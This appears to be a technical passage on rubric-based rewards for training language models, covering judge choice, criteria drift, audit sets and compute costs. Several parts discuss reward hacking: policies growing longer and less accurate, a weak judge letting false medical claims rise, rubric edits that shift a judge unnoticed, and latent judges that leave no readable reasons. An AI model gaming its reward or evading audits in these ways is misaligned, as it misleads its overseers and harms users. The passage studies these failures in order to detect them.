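Changing the judge can change the standard even if every criterion stays the same. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) applied one model's rubrics with several judges. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 62.4% with Qwen3-8B, 43.9% with OLMo-3-7B and 28.7% with Mistral-7B. Chen and colleagues consider it a methodological flaw to write rubrics once and apply them to all models, because rubrics from different models vary so much.

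*GenRubric* (2026) is more reassuring, since its main conclusions held when the researchers replaced the judge. But those conclusions are about which models write the best rubrics, and that ranking can stay the same even when many individual verdicts change. A developer who replaces a judge halfway through training needs to know whether the individual verdicts change.

The provider of a hosted model may also update it even if the developer changes nothing. This can't happen when the developer holds the model's weights.

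### When a fixed standard goes stale

The policy learns less from a fixed rubric as more of the rubric's criteria get the same verdict on every rollout. For example, once every answer to the sertraline question gives the warning and explains the steps, 60% of the first rubric's weight no longer affects the update. A fixed reward model instead becomes outdated as the answers it scores grow less like those in its training data.

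Wu and colleagues tested whether the standard has to keep changing. They trained policies with a shared rubric under four arrangements. Averaging their results over seven benchmarks gives:

| Shared rubric | Average |
|---|---|
| First draft, never changed | 53.1 |
| Revised during training, with no record of earlier revisions | 53.2 |
| Final version from an earlier run, fixed from the start | 54.5 |
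| Revised during training, with a record | 54.8 |

The final rubric, held fixed, achieved about 86% of the gain from continuous revision, and the remaining 0.2 points could be noise. Most of the benefit therefore came from having better criteria rather than from changing them during the run. A developer could revise the rubric in a trial run, have people audit the result, and then freeze the rubric for the real run. The final rubric may fit another family of policies less well, because different models make different mistakes.

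### Criteria that follow the answers

People also revise their standards when they see answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine participants grade a language model's outputs and build automatic checks for them. Participants needed criteria to grade, but they worked out many of them by grading. The researchers called this criteria drift.

Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required every name the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing outputs that often broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most names. That may have been a sensible correction, or they may have lowered the standard to fit the model. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because participants were adapting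 them to the outputs they saw.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of revision. Before each update, the method compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. A language model, o3-mini, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight of these criteria to each prompt's human-written rubric.

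For the sertraline question, only one of the two answers might suggest a symptom diary. The model could then add a criterion that rewards the diary, and the next update would make diaries more common. Comparing the answers shows only that they differ, so whether the diary counts as an improvement depends on o3-mini's judgment.

The researchers support the method by showing that the error in an update is at most proportional to the total weight of the true criteria missing from the rubric, so adding those criteria lowers the bound. The argument depends on each added criterion belonging to the true standard and having the right weight, because a mistaken criterion would add its own error.

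They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the extra criteria:

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | The same, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Held-out human rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Fixed human rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 61.0 |
| With general requirements added | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 59.4 |
| With criteria from comparisons (previous step as control) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 63.2 |

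The AlpacaEval gain over fixed rubrics fell from 8.6 points to 2.4 when corrected for length, so longer answers probably explain much of the original gain. The last column is better evidence because people wrote its rubrics and the method never changed them. Human criteria also stayed in the training reward throughout, which limited how far the standard could move.

### Training the writer and the policy together

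EvoLM removes the human criteria. A single network, Qwen3-8B, both writes the rubrics and answers the prompts, and its training alternates between the two jobs every 50 steps. While it learns to answer, a small judge that never changes, Qwen3-1.7B, scores eight answers per prompt against one rubric. While it learns to write rubrics, it sees pairs made from a current answer and one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. The method assumes that the later answer is better:

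reward for a rubric = 0.7 × (score of later answer − score of earlier answer) + 0.3 if the format is valid

Suppose a rubric gives the later answer 0.8 and the earlier one 0.5. The rubric earns 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.3 = 0.51. A rubric that reverses those scores earns 0.09.

The rubrics became more specific with training. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained rubric writer listed five general steps, while the trained one put 80% of the weight on whether the answer was 144. This helps a small judge, which only has to look for a number, but if the rubric has the wrong number, the policy learns the mistake.

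Li and colleagues compared the trained policies on twelve benchmarks. The last two columns separate the two coding benchmarks from the other ten:

| Reward | Average of twelve | Two coding benchmarks | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 59.7 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 61.9 | 67.7 |
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 67.5 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Writer trained first, then policy | 68.3 | 74.0 | 67.2 |
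| Both trained together | 69.3 | 77.4 | 67.7 |

The lead that training both together has over untrained rubrics comes entirely from coding. On AlpacaEval, the open-ended benchmark in the set, training both together gave a score of 42.2, below the 45.9 for untrained rubrics.

The assumption that later answers are better is also risky. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy became longer and less accurate as training went on. If that happened here, a rubric that rewarded length would separate later answers from earlier ones and earn a high reward. The policy would then write still longer answers, which would seem to confirm the rubric. Nothing outside the system would correct the error, and the fixed judge wouldn't either, because it applies whatever criteria it receives. As with DeepSeek-V4's policy, which judges its own answers, one network's mistakes can affect both the answers and their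 rewards.

There is some evidence that this didn't happen. On HealthBench, the trained writer's rubrics ranked pairs of answers the same way as expert rubrics 58.4% of the time, up from 53.0% before training, though guessing would give about 50%. Li and colleagues also tested a way to make pairs without assuming progress. The policy generates a question that an existing answer might be responding to, then answers that question. The method treats the new answer as worse because it may have missed the original question. Using these pairs lowered the average by only 0.7 points, to 68.6.

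### Testing every change against a fixed set

A developer can give any of these systems an outside reference by keeping a set of answer pairs that people have judged:

1. Collect pairs from every subject the reward will cover, and have people choose the better answer in each. Also label which answer is more cautious, longer or warmer.
2. Keep the pairs out of training and away from anyone, or any model, that edits the criteria.
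3. Re-score the whole set whenever the base model, writer, judge or criteria change.
4. List the pairs whose preferred answer reversed, and count the direction of the reversals for each label.

Suppose there are 500 pairs and the old and new versions agree on 94% of them. That sounds stable, but the direction of the other 30 matters:

| | New version prefers the cautious answer | New version prefers the other answer |
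|---|---|---|
| **Old version preferred the cautious answer** | 247 | 3 |
| **Old version preferred the other answer** | 27 | 223 |

Of the 30 reversals, 27 favour the more cautious answer. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 120,000 tests. The reversals raise the share of cautious choices only slightly, from 50% to 54.8%, but over many training steps a policy could turn that preference into a habit of sending every patient to a doctor without answering the question.

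Accuracy might not reveal the shift. If the human judges side with the old version on 15 of the 30 reversals and with the new one on the other 15, both versions have the same accuracy. So someone should read all 30 pairs. If people preferred the cautious answer in most of them, the new version may have corrected a fault.

The subjects the set covers matter as much as its size. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that rubric edits which pass benchmark checks can still shift a judge's preferences outside the benchmark, and that the shift can carry over to a model trained with that judge.

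Scoring the set twice with the old version shows how many reversals come from noise in the judge, or from random variation between drafts if the writer also runs again. When both the writer and the judge have changed, the developer can pair the old specifications with the new judge, and the new specifications with the old judge, to see which change caused the shift. The developer also needs to compare each version with the original, because ten changes that each move five pairs towards caution could add up to 10 percentage points, though none would look alarming by itself.

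Inherited values need a different comparison because there is no earlier version without them. The developer can check whether the reward's disagreements with the human judges are mostly in the same direction, or build the same reward on two base models and compare the results.

The fixed set can't detect a stale standard. If neither its answers nor the reward has changed, the scores will barely move, however different the policy's current answers are. To detect one, the developer has to collect new pairs from the current policy, have people judge them, and report the results separately. Because people's criteria drift too, the graders should also rejudge some of the old pairs without seeing the earlier verdicts.

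## Working out the cost

Training budgets often cover only computation, so they omit the time people spend judging fresh pairs. A single reward model costs the most before training starts and very little afterwards, whereas per-prompt specifications need work on every prompt and then a language model to judge every answer.

### A formula for each design

Let *P* be the number of prompts, *G* the number of rollouts per prompt and *E* the number of passes through the prompts. Every design then has to score *N* = *P* × *G* × *E* answers:

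| Design | Cost before training | Cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Single reward model** | *L* + *T* | *N* × *s* |
| **Generative reward model** | *L* + *T* | *N* × *V* × *j* |
| **Shared rubric** | *w* + *r* | *N* × *j* |
| **Per-prompt specification** | *P* × (*w* + *fr*) | *N* × *j* |

*L* is the cost of preference labels and *T* is the cost of training the network. *w* is the cost of writing one rubric or specification, *r* is the cost of reviewing one, and *f* is the share that people review. *s* is the cost of a pass through the single reward model, *j* is the cost of judging an answer once, and *V* is the number of judgments a generative model averages.

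For example, 13,000 prompts with 8 rollouts each produce 104,000 responses to score every time training goes through the data. A single learned reward model needs one forward pass per response. If each prompt's specification has 10 criteria, scoring the same responses takes either 104,000 long judge calls that each cover all ten criteria or 1.04 million short calls that each cover one.

Each short call processes the prompt and the answer again. In the medical runs of Yazdani and colleagues, a call for one criterion averaged 1,137 input tokens and 6 output tokens. At that average, 1.04 million calls process about 1.2 billion input tokens. If each criterion takes 40 tokens, the long calls process only about 156 million. But a long call may generate several hundred tokens of reasoning, and generating tokens is slower than processing input. Serving software can also keep the repeated text in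 memory if the criterion comes last, so short calls don't necessarily cost ten times as much.

### GPU-hours and money

When Weng and colleagues measured a per-prompt design, scoring took 247 seconds per step with the judge running on 16 H800 GPUs. If that test used their standard batch of 512 answers, scoring took 7.7 GPU-seconds per answer, and 104,000 answers would take about 223 GPU-hours. This is a rough estimate because their rubrics may not average ten criteria.

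Writing the specifications can take more compute than a pass of judging. An open model with 397 billion parameters took about 6 hours on 16 GPUs to write rubrics for 1,865 prompts. At that rate, 13,000 prompts would need about 670 GPU-hours, nearly the same as the 672 GPU-hours of policy training in the team's least compute-intensive run. GPT-5 wrote rubrics for the same 1,865 prompts in about 10 minutes through an API, where the developer pays for tokens instead of GPUs.

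As a rule of thumb, a reward model needs about two operations per parameter for each token when scoring and about six when training. Suppose the model has 8 billion parameters, each conversation has 2,000 tokens, and a GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second. Scoring 104,000 answers then takes 2.3 GPU-hours, about a hundredth of the judge's time. Training on 290,000 pairs, the amount of curated data in Skywork's early test, takes about 39 GPU-hours.

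To compare these with people's time, assume $2 per GPU-hour and $100 per hour for an expert. These are round numbers for illustration, not quoted prices. Experts take 3 minutes to compare two answers, 15 to write a specification and 10 to review one. A new reward model needs 10,000 human comparisons, and a language model labels the other 280,000 pairs at the judge's cost per answer. Every design gets 50 hours of auditing, enough to review 300 specifications. For two passes through the data, the budget is:

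| | Existing reward model | New reward model | Specifications by a model | Specifications by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels or writing | – | $50,000 | – | $325,000 |
| Machine labels or writing | – | $1,200 | $1,340 | – |
| Training the reward model | – | $80 | – | – |
| Audit | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Scoring | $10 | $10 | $890 | $890 |
| **Total** | **$5,010** | **$56,290** | **$7,230** | **$330,890** |

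People's time is the largest cost in every column, so the total depends far more on whether experts write the criteria than on the price of a judge call. HealthBench has 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, and few developers could afford that for every training set. Using an existing reward model is cheapest, but only if its standard suits the task.

The table omits the reference judges that detect reward hacking. Suppose each step uses 32 prompts and three reference judges check 300 answers every 25 steps. One pass then needs about 144,000 extra verdicts, 14% as many as the training judge gives, and verdicts from stronger models usually cost more.

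### Where the balance tips

Reusing prompts spreads the cost of writing specifications over more training, but the judge still costs more per pass than a reward model. On these assumptions, model-written specifications cost $49,940 less than a new reward model before training and $441 more for each pass. The reward model becomes cheaper only after about 113 passes. Weng and colleagues' runs made about two passes each, so reaching that point would take more than 50 such runs on the same prompts.

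If every pass uses 13,000 prompts that the developer has never used before, the reward model becomes cheaper sooner, from the ninth set onwards. Each set needs new specifications and another audit, at about $6,790 including judging, whereas the reward model scores a set for $5. The comparison assumes that the reward model stays accurate on new prompts, which the developer would have to check.

Written criteria are cheaper to revise. Suppose that, after the two passes, a developer with an existing reward model changes the standard for a tenth of the prompts. Relabelling takes 2,000 new comparisons, which cost $10,000, plus retraining. Rewriting 1,300 specifications and reviewing 100 of them costs about $1,800. Even with two more passes of judging, the specifications then cost $9,920 in total, against about $15,100 for the reward model. A small edit to the specifications, such as using a program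 to replace a wrong phrase, may cost almost nothing. Instead of relabelling, the developer could add written rules to the reward model's score, as Mu and colleagues did, and avoid retraining.

### Overheads in training runs

A judge also slows training if the policy has to wait for its scores. Weng and colleagues reduced the delay by scoring finished answers while the policy was still writing others. The last column multiplies their step times by the number of GPUs in use, 16 for the policy and another 16 whenever there is a judge:

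| Reward | Seconds per step | Increase | GPU-seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 313 | – | 5,008 |
| Qwen3.5 judge, after all answers are finished | 563 | 79.9% | 18,016 |
| Qwen3.5 judge, overlapping with writing | 449 | 43.5% | 14,368 |
| Faster Qwen3 judge, overlapping | 337 | 7.7% | 10,784 |

Reserving GPUs for the judge more than doubles the GPU time, even though the run takes only 7.7% longer. The team shared its judge service between runs, so the actual increase in GPU time may have been smaller. It also turned off the judge's written reasoning for criteria with a weight of 1 or 2, with no noticeable loss of quality in early trials.

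With longer rubrics, judging takes up most of the training time. Yazdani and colleagues' medical runs needed about 7,700 judge requests per step, or 30 for each answer. Judging took 1,451 of the 2,274 seconds in a typical step.

Skipping uninformative criteria cut requests by 49% when half the criteria were judged. Training steps took only 24% to 29% less time, because writing the answers and updating the policy took as long as before. Estimating which criteria are informative took 0.9 to 7.6 GPU-hours per dataset beforehand. The choice of criteria matters, since judging a random half with ordinary summed scores lowered the trained policy's results by 2.3 points.

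Comparisons between training methods can hide how much computation each one uses. Li and colleagues ran every method for 500 policy updates, but two of the alternatives to EvoLM used much more computation per update. One refined its rubrics repeatedly, and the other wrote a new rubric for each rollout.

### Shorter judgments and fewer comparisons

A judge spends much of its time writing its reasons. In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called LatentGRM to replace these written reasons with a short series of vectors. Each vector is a weighted mixture of the numerical codes for several words and stands for about eight tokens of written evaluation. The judge produces the vectors one after another and then names the better answer.

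On one set of chats, LatentGRM reduced the average judgment from 660 steps to 74. Total judging time fell by a factor of 6.1 to 7.0 across four test sets. This was less than the ninefold cut in steps, partly because the judge still has to read the rubric and both answers. With five votes per pair, LatentGRM's accuracy averaged 69.0% over eight test sets, compared with 68.1% for a judge of the same size that wrote out its reasons. The experiments didn't use LatentGRM to train a policy.

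The saving comes from having the judge produce vectors instead of text, which makes auditing harder because the log no longer contains readable reasons. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to turn the vectors back into text. That model identified almost perfectly which criteria an answer had met, but it was tested on vectors made by compressing existing written evaluations, not on vectors the judge had produced itself.

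Comparing answers with each other often trains better policies than scoring them separately, but eight rollouts make 28 pairs to compare. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a way to rank them with fewer judge calls. For each prompt, it keeps a few earlier answers in order of quality. The judge places each new answer in this list with one call, and a further call ranks any answers that landed in the same gap. The system then adds some of the new answers to the list and removes old ones that no longer help.

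The experiment trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts for four passes, with three to five criteria per prompt:

| Reward | Judge calls | Judge tokens | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 35.0 |
| One rating per answer | 31,000 | 25 million | 53.1 |
| One rating per criterion | 144,000 | 87 million | 48.6 |
| Ranking against stored answers | 37,000 | 89 million | 57.3 |
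| Comparing every pair | 104,000 | 201 million | 57.7 |

Ranking against stored answers came close to the result of comparing every pair of answers, with less than half the tokens. It needed hardly more calls than rating each answer once, but 3.5 times as many tokens, because the judge also reads the stored answers in each call. A developer should therefore budget by tokens rather than calls. The run that judged each criterion separately also combined its scores differently, so its low result doesn't show that separate verdicts are worse. The same judge model scored the training answers and all four benchmarks, which may inflate the results of every trained policy.

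The stored answers first came from a public dataset that had already ranked them. Another run instead stored the policy's own first answers and kept the list fixed after the first pass. It used 61 million tokens and averaged 56.5. This version has no stored answers to compare against on the first pass, so it suits prompts that the developer will reuse.

Comparing every pair on every criterion takes the most requests. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the number per prompt as *K* × *G*(*G* − 1)/2, where *K* is the number of criteria. The worked example would need 280 requests per prompt, or 3.64 million per pass. Asking about all the criteria in one request per pair cuts the total to 364,000. In the paper's experiment, combining the criteria this way averaged 62.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for separate requests.

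### Training without a judge

A policy can also learn from a rubric without anyone scoring its answers. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model writes much better answers when it can read the rubric, an effect that Mahmoud and colleagues also measured.

The method makes two copies of the model. The student receives only the prompt and writes one answer. The teacher, whose weights never change, receives the prompt, the rubric and the student's answer, and gives a probability for every possible next token at each position in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so every token provides a signal, whereas GRPO derives its signal from one score for the whole answer.

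GRPO needed 80 judge calls per prompt (16 rollouts in each of five passes), even though each call covered the whole rubric. The total was about 1.0 million calls for the medical prompts and 1.6 million for the science ones. Self-distillation needed no judge calls and raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. These averages cover four policies and two benchmarks per subject. The team ran most settings only once, so it treats differences below one point as ties.

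In the worked example, self-distillation would need 13,000 answers per pass instead of 104,000, plus 13,000 readings by the teacher. The developer still has to pay for writing and reviewing the specifications. The student can't learn much beyond what the teacher does when it reads the rubric, and it gained only about 20% of the teacher's advantage on medical rubrics and 11% on science ones. A developer can measure that advantage before training by testing the model with and without the rubrics in its prompt.

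### When a cheap judge costs more

When the stronger GPT-OSS-120B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the judge, GRPO's best science score for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 36.3 to 39.2, ahead of self-distillation's 35.9. In medicine, the two methods were level. Paying for a better judge can therefore improve the policy, though not in every subject.

A weak judge can also do damage, as the rise in wrongly credited criteria showed. Rezaei and colleagues had a language model check the medical claims in answers from the Qwen2.5-7B runs. The starting policy made 15.8 claims per answer, of which 30.5% were false. After GRPO with the weak judge, the model made 38.4 claims per answer, of which 45.1% were false. False claims per answer rose from about 5 to 17, compared with 9 after self-distillation. The checker can make mistakes, but the difference is large.

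Based on Weng and colleagues' timings, an 800-step run on 32 reserved GPUs takes about 3,190 GPU-hours with the slower judge and 2,400 with the faster one. The faster judge saves 25%, but the complete reward scored 78.1 with it at ranking answers on RewardBench 2, compared with 85.1 with the slower judge. If a failed run has to be repeated with the slower judge, starting with the faster one saves money on average only when the chance of failure is below 25%. This assumes that the developer notices the failure before releasing the model.

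Cheap judges are safer to use when the criteria leave them little to work out, as EvoLM's trained rubrics did for its small judge. For example, the criterion "names dizziness or poor sleep" suits a small judge better than "explains the risks of stopping". Extra money may therefore be better spent on the specifications than on the judge.

Before choosing a cheap judge, a developer can compare its scores with a stronger judge's on the same 300 answers. At ten criteria per answer, each judge gives 3,000 verdicts, about 0.3% of the number in one pass. The developer needs to repeat the test during training, because agreement on the first answers doesn't show how the cheap judge will score later ones, which come from a policy that has been trained on its verdicts.
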